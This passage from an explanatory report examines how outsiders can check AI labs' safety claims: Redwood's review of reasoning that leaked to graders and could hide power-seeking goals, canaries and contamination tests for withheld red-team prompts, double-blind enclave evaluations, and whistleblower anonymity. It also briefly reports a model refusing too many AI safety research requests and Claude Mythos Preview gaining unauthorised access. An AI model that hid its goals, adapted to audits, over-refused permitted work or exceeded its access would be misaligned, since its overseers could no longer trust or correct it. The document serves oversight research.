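1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's review prints the result as 1.5e-4, which is 15 in 100,000 and ten times too high. The printed figure would be right for the case in which the reasoning changes 1% of the affected grader's scores, since 1.5% × 1% is 0.00015.

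The mistake makes this scenario look more threatening than it is, but correcting it doesn't rule the scenario out. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the corrected rate, about 150 million of those would come from episodes in which the model lost reward for mentioning power. If an episode averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be 15,000 episodes, all discouraging the same kind of remark. A model could plausibly learn from that many.

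The monitorability score might not reflect the change. If a model mentions such a goal in one episode per 1,000, a test with 2,000 episodes has a 14% chance of containing no mention at all, even when the leak has done no damage. The model could also stop making these rare remarks while its reasoning stayed just as informative about everything else. Redwood thinks the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but the lab would lose an early warning that the model had dangerous goals.

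To address the possibility of small effects, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning during training. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and the pressure wasn't enough to change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model might learn to drop a rare confession much sooner than it learns to sound more confident, and Redwood asked for further experiments on such remarks.

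### Facts that only OpenAI has

Whether a small effect could add up depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. Redwood Research calls this the most important fact missing from the account. It suspects that even a fraction of 0.00015 of the run would exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. That comparison is less certain for the power-seeking scenario, where the correct fraction is ten times smaller.

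OpenAI staff also told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. Those reasons may have been good. If a model had mentioned power-seeking goals in one of every 1,000 episodes, people or monitoring software would probably have noticed, provided they read enough episodes. An outsider can't tell whether they read enough. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, which made the account much easier to assess.

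Redwood concluded that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It put the chance that the leak had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or other worrying matters at perhaps 3%. Both numbers are judgements that depend on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company's case looks very reasonable if the undisclosed facts support it, and somewhat weaker if a reader gives no weight to claims without published evidence. Redwood says the account is "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people.

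Redwood suggested a measurement that would narrow the disagreement. It is the average difference between rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards over the training run. If access lowered the average reward by 0.002 points and rewards had a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio would be 0.001. On Redwood's rough assumption that small effects add up in proportion, a million affected episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 1,000 episodes in which the reward depended only on the reasoning. OpenAI could publish the ratio without revealing the size of the run, but outsiders would still need the number of affected episodes to work out the total effect. An average could also hide the kind of leak that Redwood worries about most, in which the grader reacts strongly to one rare remark and ignores the rest of the reasoning.

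## Checking that test questions and red-team prompts do not reach training

Training data can run to trillions of words, too many for anyone to read, and few labs will let an outsider search it. But a prompt that gets into training may leave a trace in the finished model. A checker can look for the prompt's text in the data or the model's output, or for a suspiciously high score on prompts the lab says it withheld.

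### Planting a canary and looking for it

The evaluator attaches a canary, usually a string of characters, to every test item. If the test file ends up in the training data, the string normally goes with it.

Some canaries are public. According to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark (a standard set of test questions), includes such strings so that developers can find the questions and filter them out. Anthropic uses canaries to exclude the public datasets in its alignment tests from training. Public canaries help only developers who want to keep their training data clean, because a developer who wants a better score can delete the strings.

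A public canary is also a poor way to detect leaks. If the lab's filter removes every file that contains the string, a later search for the string will find nothing, even if someone copied the questions without it. So the checker should also plant canaries that the filter isn't set to remove, with a different one in each place that holds the prompts, such as the red team's folder, a contractor's copy and the test server's logs. If one turns up in the training data, the checker can tell which copy leaked.

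*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses the same 28-character canary in its public files and on every item of its private test set. If a model reproduces the canary, investigators have to find out whether the model's developers used the public files before they can conclude that the private set leaked. A separate canary for the private set would have avoided this problem.

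Their method of searching a model's output is more useful. A program first looks for an exact copy of the canary, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then slides a 28-character window along the text and counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn each stretch into the canary. One wrong character gives a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or 96%. The first 22 characters are the project's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens, which a model could guess. A model that got only those right would score at least 79%, so the threshold for a match has to be higher. The last six characters provide the real evidence, because if someone picked them at random from the 16 hexadecimal digits, a guess would be right about once in 17 million tries.

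To test a finished model, the checker gives it the first part of the canary and sees whether it supplies the rest. A model may have trained on the string once without memorising it, so a failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the model never saw it. A checker with access to the model's internal probabilities can run a more sensitive test by comparing the real canary with 999 random strings in the same format. If the model had never seen any of them, the real canary would be the most probable only one time in 1,000.

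None of these searches can find prompts that have been paraphrased. A developer who wants more training data, with no intent to hide anything, may ask a language model to rewrite 200 prompts in 50 ways each. The rewritten prompts will contain the attack but not the canary.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes an alternative that puts the marker in the wording of the questions. A language model rewrites each question, slightly favouring words from a secret list, and a model trained on the result picks up a faint preference for those words. This marker is harder to delete than a string at the top of a file, though a thorough rewrite by another model would probably weaken it. The paper also reports that using test questions in just 8 of 10,000 training steps raised a small model's scores by about 10%.

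### How often exposure tests get it wrong

When the evaluator planted no marker in advance, researchers have to look for signs that a model has seen the questions. A popular test gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured this test's errors on seven openly available models. The study used sixty problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, as questions the models should not have seen.

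When given 40% or 60% of an unseen problem, no model completed the rest word for word. When given 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem. A looser test that counts close matches in wording gave false alarms for up to 6.7% of problems, even with the 60% prompt.

The test can also miss exposure. Anand cites earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in a well-known benchmark, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. A later model, made by training it further, completed only 2.6%. The later model may have kept the benefit of having seen the problems but lost the ability to recite them, though Anand's results don't prove this. Anand recommends treating a clean result as weak evidence. To reduce false alarms, a checker should also give the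 same questions to unrelated models, because a question they can all complete is probably predictable.

Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier training on test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that even a brief round made such training much harder to detect.

Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of a question, since text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. In Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, three leading methods gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 trials, or 60%. One of them did much better, with 28 of 32 trials right, when it could compare the suspect questions with closely matched questions that the model had never seen.

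The number of questions matters as well. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for planning such a test. Let p be the share of the test items that the model saw in training. Let e be the average difference in score between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the exposure, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the checker needs about

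n = (2.49 / (p × e))²

items. Shihab and colleagues also estimated how strong the trace is, by training a small model on 200 items, with four copies of each, and comparing it with a copy that hadn't seen them. The trace measured 1.01 for exact text, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for text with the words shuffled. Seeing only the answers left no measurable trace. The versions differed in how much text the model saw, so the comparison between them is rough. But if these figures serve as values of e, and 10% of the items leaked, a checker would need about 610 items to detect exact copies and about 1,260 to detect paraphrases.

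Even these numbers may be too low. When Shihab and colleagues tested sample sizes from the formula, most of them small, the chance of detection was below 80% in all nine settings that passed their checks, and only 1% in one of them. They recommend first simulating the actual test on known examples. They also point out that the results are hard to interpret without a matched set of questions that the model has definitely not seen, which an outsider testing a closed model usually lacks. An evaluator who plans ahead can make such a set.

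### Comparing withheld prompts with fresh ones

In the comparison test, the checker scores the new model on prompts that might have leaked and on similar prompts that never left the evaluator. If the model does clearly better on the first group, something about those prompts probably reached its developers. Like a swap test, this doesn't require anyone to recognise leaked text.

In a constructed example, an evaluator writes 1,000 red-team prompts and has a computer split them randomly in half. Before work on the new model starts, she tries one half on the old model and keeps 200 prompts that draw a harmful answer. These go into the red team's folder, and the lab promises to withhold them from the developers. The other half stays on her own computer. After training finishes, she tries that half on the old model in exactly the same way and again keeps 200 that draw a harmful answer. She then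 gives all 400 prompts to the new model.

| | Withheld prompts | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeated the old model | 200 | 200 |
| Prompts that the new model handles safely | 140 | 110 |
| Share fixed | 70% | 55% |

The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.048

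or 4.8 points. The gap is therefore about 3.1 standard errors. If nothing had leaked, chance would produce a gap this large in this direction only about once in 1,000 such tests.

The checker can't tell from this result alone how the information crossed. If the new model always handles a leaked prompt safely and fixes 55% of the others, a third of the withheld prompts must have leaked. But a detailed summary could produce the same gap even if no prompts left the folder. To distinguish between the two explanations, the checker can train a copy of the old model with only the summary, as in the earlier test of how much a summary reveals.

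The evaluator has to select the withheld and fresh prompts by the same rule, because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. Suppose half of all prompts always defeat the old model and the other half defeat it 50% of the time. The evaluator keeps a withheld prompt if it works on a single try, but keeps a fresh one only if it works three times in a row. She then tests the old model again, with no new training. It will handle about 17% of the withheld prompts safely but only 6% of the fresh ones, because more of the unreliable prompts got into the withheld set. With 200 prompts in each set, this gap of 3.6 standard errors would look like better evidence of a leak than the real one above.

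Differences in style or difficulty can also cause false alarms. Zarzecki and colleagues tested whether OLMo 2 models had trained on the MMLU and DROP benchmarks. The method that compares suspect questions with unseen ones gave a false positive in all six trials. The unseen questions came from another part of the same benchmark, and Zarzecki and colleagues think the two parts may differ in difficulty or style.

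Shihab and colleagues suggest testing, before anyone looks at the model's results, whether a separate program can tell the two sets apart from their text alone. If it can, the sets don't match. In one of their experiments, the sets came from different collections of text, and a program given one item from each could tell which was which about 95% of the time. A random split like the evaluator's avoids this problem. Whoever grades the answers also shouldn't know which set a prompt came from.

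Small gaps take many prompts to detect. With 200 prompts in each set, the checker has a 95% chance of detecting a gap of about 16 points, again with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a gap of 5 points with the same reliability, she needs about 2,000 in each. A leak can also leave no gap. If developers train on leaked role-play prompts and the model learns to resist role-play attacks in general, it will improve equally on both sets. The score would then still be a fair measure of the model's safety, even though the lab had broken its promise.

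The fresh prompts are only fresh once. If the evaluator runs them on the lab's ordinary servers, the lab may keep a copy.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems made by the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of the problems are unpublished so that developers can't train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work and would receive most of the results.

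Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the questions and solutions, apart from a set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark.

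A member of Epoch's staff said afterwards that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems for training. Because this limit on use wasn't in writing, a checker would have trouble establishing what OpenAI had promised. As he described it, the agreement also didn't rule out testing dozens of experimental models on the problems and keeping the training method whose model scored best. OpenAI later went further, saying it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders had no way to check either claim.

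Epoch responded with the set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This wall is limited because mathematicians or a strong model could work out some of the answers. The set still helps to check for training on the solutions, because a model trained on the other 250 should do worse on these 50.

The results published in 2025 didn't settle the matter. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse reported that the best model in Epoch's own tests, also from OpenAI, scored between 15% and 19%, and that o3 came third. The drop from 25% doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch thought OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Another testing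 organisation said that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release.

A combined score for 290 problems can't show whether o3 did better on those whose solutions OpenAI had. A separate score on the 50 whose solutions OpenAI didn't have would help, but would reveal only a large effect. If a model solves about 25% of problems, the gap between a set of 50 and a set of 250 has a standard error of 6.7 points. Training on the solutions would have to raise the score by about 22 points for a 95% chance of detecting it. Epoch would also have to choose the 50 by the same rule as the rest. If it wrote them later and they turned out harder, the gap would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had trained on the solutions.

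FrontierMath has since grown to 350 problems, of which only 12 are public, according to Our World in Data. Scores have also risen a lot, which makes the comparison less useful, because a model that solves nearly every problem in both groups will show almost no gap between them.

### Anthropic's oversight as a "test set"

Anthropic treats its whole system of oversight as a held-out set, with a rule against training on its monitoring and audits. The company says it doesn't use them to try out fixes either.

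Anthropic describes three separate collections of data: the monitoring or audit data that reveals a problem, a simple test that staff build to recreate it, and the training data for the fix. Developers can run the test as often as they like while they work on the fix. For example, a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests.

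Anthropic admits that its findings still influence training indirectly. After staff tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the company added several training environments that penalised behaviour they had seen, such as gaining access the model wasn't supposed to have. It says it developed these environments without repeatedly checking them against any evaluation, and deliberately made them different from its tests. It considers the risk of overfitting low.

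Acting on audit results seems a sensible way to run a safety programme, since a lab that never did so would have little reason to audit. But it makes the claim "We don't train against the audits" difficult to test, because the claim could be true even if developers learn a good deal about what the audits look for.

Part of the claim is easy to check. Someone with access to the training code can search it for any reward or data filter that uses a monitor's output. They can also put a canary (a unique string) in the audit prompts and search the training data for that string. As with the reasoning that reached graders, they have to inspect what the software did, not just the policy.

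To check the indirect influence, she needs a dated record of every finding, who received it, what they changed and how often they reran the audit. Choosing a model by its audit results can make it look safer than it is, even if nobody trains on the audit's prompts. Suppose the lab trains five equally safe versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest failure rate in the audit. If chance typically moves that rate by 2 percentage points, the released version will look, on average, about 2.3 points safer than it is.

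To measure the total effect of any leaks, auditors could write 40 scenarios for each kind of misbehaviour, use 20 chosen at random in their normal work, and keep the other 20 secret until training ends. A model that behaves much better in the 20 used in normal work has adapted to the audit, whatever route the information took. The lab wouldn't have to leave a known danger unfixed, because developers would still hear about every kind of problem. The hidden scenarios would have to come from people who don't discuss them with developers. An outside organisation could write them, but it would then have difficulty running them on the lab's model without showing them to the lab.

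### How a double-blind test works

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a pilot that tries to solve this problem. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that usually either the evaluator gives the developer the prompts or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights. In a double-blind test, the prompts and weights both go into a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory even the computer's owner can't read.

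Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method, which depends on features that the manufacturer builds into the chip.

1. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Someone who examined the memory from outside would see only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

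3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing these fingerprints. This is called attestation.

4. The evaluator and the developer each ask for the report and include a new random number in the request. The report has to contain that number, so nobody can send an old one. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has agreed to.

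5. If everything matches, the developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends her prompts, both through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. Each side approves the code, the enclave runs the test, and the results go only to those the two sides have chosen.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the expected software is running. That software could still contain an instruction to copy the prompts to the developer. Ideally, outsiders can read the source code, build it themselves, and check that they get the same fingerprint. A developer may want to keep some of its code secret, so Trask and colleagues also propose an allow-list, which limits the hidden parts to approved operations that can't send anything out of the enclave, such as adding two tables of numbers.

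### What the pilot tested

In the pilot, two organisations tested one of the developer's small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on checking AI systems, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

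The test ran on one Nvidia processor in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the test, had run a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation in that trial took under two hours once everything was in the enclave.

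The main finding of the technical report on the 2026 pilot is that two organisations can run such a test with material they really want to keep secret. The report contains no scores for Gemini. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing an earlier Nvidia article, and say that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They haven't yet tried using many processors together, which larger models will need.

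### What the evaluators still had to trust

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report is more cautious.

| How prompts could escape | Protection | What the evaluator had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the computer's memory | The chips encrypt it | The chip makers' designs, and their care with secret keys |
| Someone loads different software | Attestation | Google's services, which signed and verified the report |
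| The approved software copies the prompts | Code inspection and the allow-list | Google's own code, some of which nobody outside could inspect |

The last two rows are the most problematic because outsiders couldn't fully check the software. Trask and colleagues found that rewriting the model's software to use only open-source parts would take too much engineering work, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor covered by the allow-list. AVERI knew and accepted this. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders couldn't build an identical copy because the build process uses private signing keys.

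The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to read the data, and neither has much reason to. In this test, however, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the cloud company itself. Intel's and Nvidia's hardware still made an ordinary leak much less likely, for instance through a server log that somebody later adds to the training data, but it gave weaker protection against a deliberate effort by Google. Running the same test in another company's cloud, with someone else verifying the attestation, would solve part of the problem, but the code would still be hidden.

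Enclaves also have ordinary bugs. The security company Trail of Bits audited a different enclave system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The problems included settings that the system loaded after it had taken the fingerprint.

Even a perfect enclave protects prompts only while they are inside it. An evaluator also has to know whether the model in the enclave is the one customers will use, which was part of the confusion over o3. She could send both the enclave's model and the public service several hundred questions she doesn't mind revealing, and compare how often each answer comes up.

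## Checking that a reporter's identity stays hidden

When an employee reports a safety problem anonymously, the wall has to keep her name from anyone at the lab who could hold the report against her, especially her managers and the people she is complaining about. The report itself has to cross the wall, because someone has to read it to act on it.

Labs offer both confidential and anonymous reporting, and staff can easily confuse the two. Someone at the lab knows who wrote a confidential report and has promised not to tell, whereas nobody there is supposed to know who wrote an anonymous one. A checker can do little to test that promise, but she can test whether the lab's systems or the text of a report reveal the author.

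Reporters have good reason to want their identities hidden. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation, and that only 13% had reported anonymously. Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, who are more likely than most to have given their names, so the study can't show how much anonymity would have helped.

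### What the labs promise

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. It revised the reporting policy in February 2026 and posted the revision publicly in March. Staff can use a hotline run by another company, and Anthropic says it "cannot unmask" anyone who reports anonymously there. Anthropic guarantees anonymity only on the hotline, so an employee who raises the same concern by email has to rely on the recipient's discretion.

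Anthropic also says that it will test the hotline periodically and update its board every quarter. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system. But "test" could mean anything from checking that a report arrives to seriously trying to identify its author. A checker should ask what the last test involved and what the results were.

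The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published at the time.

OpenAI (2026) has a broader policy, dated January, which covers misconduct and concerns about AI safety. For anonymous reports through its Integrity Line, the company says that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity" (metadata includes when and from where someone sent the report). This doesn't rule out identifying the reporter from what she wrote. An appendix for the European Union comes closer to ruling that out, because it bars OpenAI from passing on, without consent, information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce who the reporter is. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that staff outside the EU can't tell whether they have the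 same protection. It also found nothing in the policy about monitoring the system or reporting regularly to the board.

Less is public about the other large labs. The table combines the two published policies with a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades their safety practices. It also draws on the institute's notes on what each company had published.

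| Lab | Published by January 2026 | What it says about anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy for one kind of breach | The company "cannot unmask" reporters who use the hotline anonymously |
| OpenAI | General policy | The company has no access to identifying metadata |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, but no detailed policy | Anonymous reporting with technical protections, according to its survey answer |
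| xAI | No policy | Anonymous reporting, with no technical protections specified, according to its survey answer |
| Meta | Code of conduct with a link to a hotline, but no detailed policy | Not covered by the survey answers |

### Soltes's test of company hotlines

A hotline can fail before anonymity becomes an issue. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested for this by using the hotlines of large American companies as an employee might. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), a working version of the study, describes the method in detail.

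Soltes drew a random sample of 250 companies from 685 in two large stock indexes. He called each phone hotline he could find, asked whether he could make an anonymous report, and said he would call back. He also followed every web link. Of the 250 companies, 49 (about 20%) had at least one obstacle. He couldn't test another 19, mostly because outsiders couldn't see the contact details. Excluding those 19, the rate was 21%.

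Most of the 53 obstacles were mundane. Twenty were links to a hotline provider's general website that didn't show where to report on that particular company. Thirteen were incomplete or non-working websites, and two were disconnected phone lines. Soltes suspects that many of these hotlines once worked and then stopped working because nobody was checking them.

Soltes then sent questions about possible misconduct to the companies that took reports by web or email. In one he asked whether the company could let a city councillor use its car park for his child's school, and in another whether it was acceptable to hold back invoices. The other two were about a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally and a manager who favoured staff who drank with a client. He spread the questions over two months and waited up to two weeks for each reply. Of the 638 questions in his results, 64 (10%) got no answer in that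 time or were closed without one. The average reply took just under five days.

These numbers measure whether a hotline works, and are much weaker evidence of whether it keeps callers anonymous. Soltes did find two clear failures of anonymity. An employee who answered one company's hotline told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and say it was the right one. Another company's "anonymous" address accepted email only from identifiable company accounts. But he saw each hotline only from the caller's side, so his test would have missed a company that secretly recorded every caller's number.

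Hiring an outside provider isn't enough either. Outside firms ran more than 90% of the phone hotlines in the sample, and two of them, NAVEX and Convercent, ran about 91% of the web ones. AIWI reports that Anthropic uses NAVEX. A specialist provider probably has better software than a lab would build, but the link to it can break, and the lab still decides what happens to the reports it receives.

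### Following a test report through the system

An insider can repeat Soltes's test and then look at what he couldn't see. The checker first needs permission from someone senior who will keep the exercise quiet, because staff who know a report is a test will handle it more carefully than usual. She then files perhaps ten reports by different routes, including a personal phone, a work laptop, a telephone call and a web form with a file attached. Each report contains its own canary and describes a problem with a made-up system, so that nobody comes under suspicion.

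As in an access check, an administrator then searches the lab's systems for the canaries, and the checker finds out who can open each copy. She also collects the notifications, because a manager who has no permission to open a report could still learn quite a lot from a message that reads "New report, London office, 16:42".

Next she logs in to the hotline as one of the lab's administrators and reads every field attached to her reports. Soltes found that web forms often asked for the location of the incident, its timing and who else knew about it. Reporters may answer without realising how much these details narrow down who they are.

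The provider may hold network addresses and phone numbers that the lab can't see. The checker should read the contract to find out how long the provider keeps them, which of its employees can look them up, and whether the lab can ask for them. She can also have the lab's lawyers request the metadata for one of the test reports. If the provider hands it over, the statement that the lab can't identify reporters is false, even if the contract forbids the disclosure.

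The lab's own equipment is probably the easiest source of identifying information to overlook. When an employee opens the hotline's website on a work laptop, the lab's network may record the visit even though encryption hides what she types. If only one laptop visited the site in the hour before a report arrived, the lab could identify the reporter without the hotline provider's help. OpenAI's published policy contains one link that appears to run through an internal shortcut. A company can log who uses such shortcuts, but it isn't public whether OpenAI does. The lab needs to tell staff that they can avoid this risk by reporting from a personal device away from the office.

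Attachments can also reveal who the reporter is. A document may store its author's name, a screenshot may show the user's initials, and a downloaded file may contain a hidden mark that identifies the account that downloaded it.

A swap test can pick up identifying clues that nobody thought to look for. Two volunteers in different teams send the same words through the same form, within a minute or so. Everything that reaches the lab should match, apart from the case number and the time. If the copies show different language settings or offices, the system is revealing something about the sender.

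Finally, the checker gives the ten reports to a security engineer who had no part in the exercise and asks him to work out who filed them, using any records he can normally reach. If he identifies even one reporter, the claim is false for the route that reporter used. If he fails on all ten, and all ten used the same route, the method could still expose up to about 26% of reporters, according to the formula for clean samples.

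### When the report identifies its author

Even a perfectly secure hotline can't hide the identity of an employee who reports something only she knew. Privacy researchers call the people who could have sent a message its anonymity set. If k people knew everything in a report and a reader has no other clues, he has a 1/k chance of guessing the author correctly, or about 8% with 12 people.

Real readers usually have other clues about who wrote a report. In a hypothetical example, a lab releases a model without a safety test that its own rules require, and 12 people know. One of them reports it. The head of the project reads the report and first rules out the two people who decided to skip the test, which raises each remaining person's chance of being the reporter to 10%.

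He then notices British spelling. Two of the ten are British. If a British colleague would spell that way 90% of the time and anyone else 5% of the time, the chance for each of the two is

0.9 / (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.05) = 0.9 / 2.2 = 41%

One of the two had objected to skipping the test in a meeting the week before. If he thinks that makes her five times as likely as anyone else to have reported it, her chance becomes

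(5 × 0.9) / (5 × 0.9 + 0.9 + 8 × 0.05) = 4.5 / 5.8 = 78%

He hasn't opened a log or asked the hotline provider for anything. His figures also leave a 22% chance that somebody else wrote the report, in which case he would be holding it against an innocent colleague.

The set of possible reporters shrinks further when the same person reports twice. If 12 people knew the facts in one report and 15 knew those in another, but only three knew both, anyone who realises that the same person wrote both reports can narrow the set to three. Hotlines often give an anonymous reporter a password so that she can come back and answer questions. This helps the investigator, but it also links the reporter's messages, and every answer may rule out a few more people.

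The access logs that help a checker find leaks can also help a manager identify a reporter. If a report quotes a document that nine people opened, the manager can find their names in the log. A lab should therefore restrict who can look up the readers of a document mentioned in a report, and should record each lookup.

The people best able to act on a report are often also the best able to guess who wrote it. AIWI says under Anthropic's December policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. At OpenAI, the compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts on the subject. In a small field, such an expert may have worked with everyone who could have written the report. Before passing a report on, the person who receives it could count how many people knew each fact in it and remove details the expert doesn't need.

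### Asking readers to guess

The 1/k figure is only a starting point, so a checker may want to measure how well people guess in practice. She can ask 40 volunteers to each write an invented report, based on a scenario that the volunteer and nine named colleagues could plausibly have known about. Readers who know these ten people, but don't manage them, then try to pick who wrote each report.

If they guessed at random, they would get about four of the 40 right. They would get eight or more only about 4% of the time, so eight is a reasonable threshold for concluding that the writing helps identify its author. If they named 14 of the 40 authors, or 35%, they would be doing about as well with ten candidates as a reader with no clues would do with three.

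A good result is weaker evidence. If readers can really identify 20% of authors, twice the rate expected by chance, a test of this size will reach the threshold only 56% of the time. A volunteer who invents a report also won't give some of the clues a real reporter might, such as having a history of complaining about the problem or looking nervous the next morning.

Some evidence on how well people guess hidden identities comes from scientific conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers. Le Goues and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2018), asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who wrote the papers. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

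This is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had a harder task than a suspicious manager would. They were free not to guess, and they had no list of ten names to choose from. Software can do better than people. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2023), Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a program that correctly attributed up to 73% of papers in collections with as many as 2,000 authors. But besides the text, the program used the names in each paper's bibliography, where researchers tend to cite themselves, and a hotline report is much shorter than a paper. Still, a manager could give a language model the report and a folder of his team's old emails, so the checker should include a model among her readers.

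Employees, too, can use a model to rewrite a report in a bland style. That should remove clues such as British spelling, though not facts that only a few people knew. They shouldn't use the lab's own assistant for this, since the lab may keep a record of the conversation.

### The search for a letter writer at Barclays

The manager considered so far has only been curious, but a manager might also actively search for the reporter. The chief executive of the British bank Barclays used the company's resources to look for a whistleblower.

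In 2016 Barclays received two anonymous letters about a former colleague of its chief executive, Jes Staley, and Staley's decision to hire him. According to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*, New York's financial regulator found that the first letter should have gone to the bank's whistleblowing team. Instead, it circulated among senior managers, and Staley saw it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two British regulators that investigated Staley, says in its *Final Notice* (2018) that on 28 June he told the bank's security department to identify the author of the first letter. The New York regulator says he wanted both authors found, but the British notice says he didn't pursue the second. Barclays said its security staff got help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author.

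The British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 in May 2018, as Morrison (2018) reported in *Barclays boss Jes Staley fined over £600,000*. He got a 30% discount for settling early. New York fined Barclays $15 million.

The letters had come by a route that Barclays didn't control, and their author stayed anonymous. But the wall still failed, because the person with the most power over the bank's staff could order a search for the author, and the security department did as he asked. An employee who heard about the search would have had good reason to keep quiet in future.

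The Financial Conduct Authority, the other British regulator, notes that the bank's whistleblowing policy covered only employees at the time. That rule works poorly for anonymous letters, because the bank can't tell whether the writer is protected without finding out who she is. New rules in September 2016 extended protection to anyone who raises a concern.

The Bank of England says that regulators required Barclays to report every year, until the end of 2020, any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The people responsible for the bank's whistleblowing system also had to vouch personally for that system. An AI lab could easily keep a similar record and show it to its board. A checker would compare the record with the security team's job tickets and searches of network logs, because an executive who has ordered a search may not disclose it.

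She could also arrange a drill in which a senior executive, with the board's agreement, asks the security team to find out who filed one of the test reports. The team should refuse and tell the board. The drill is particularly important at OpenAI, where the security department is one of the teams that may investigate reports of misconduct, so it may have both the report and the means to trace its author. After a drill or two, security staff may suspect that any such request is another test, which would be useful.

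### NASA's reporting system for pilots

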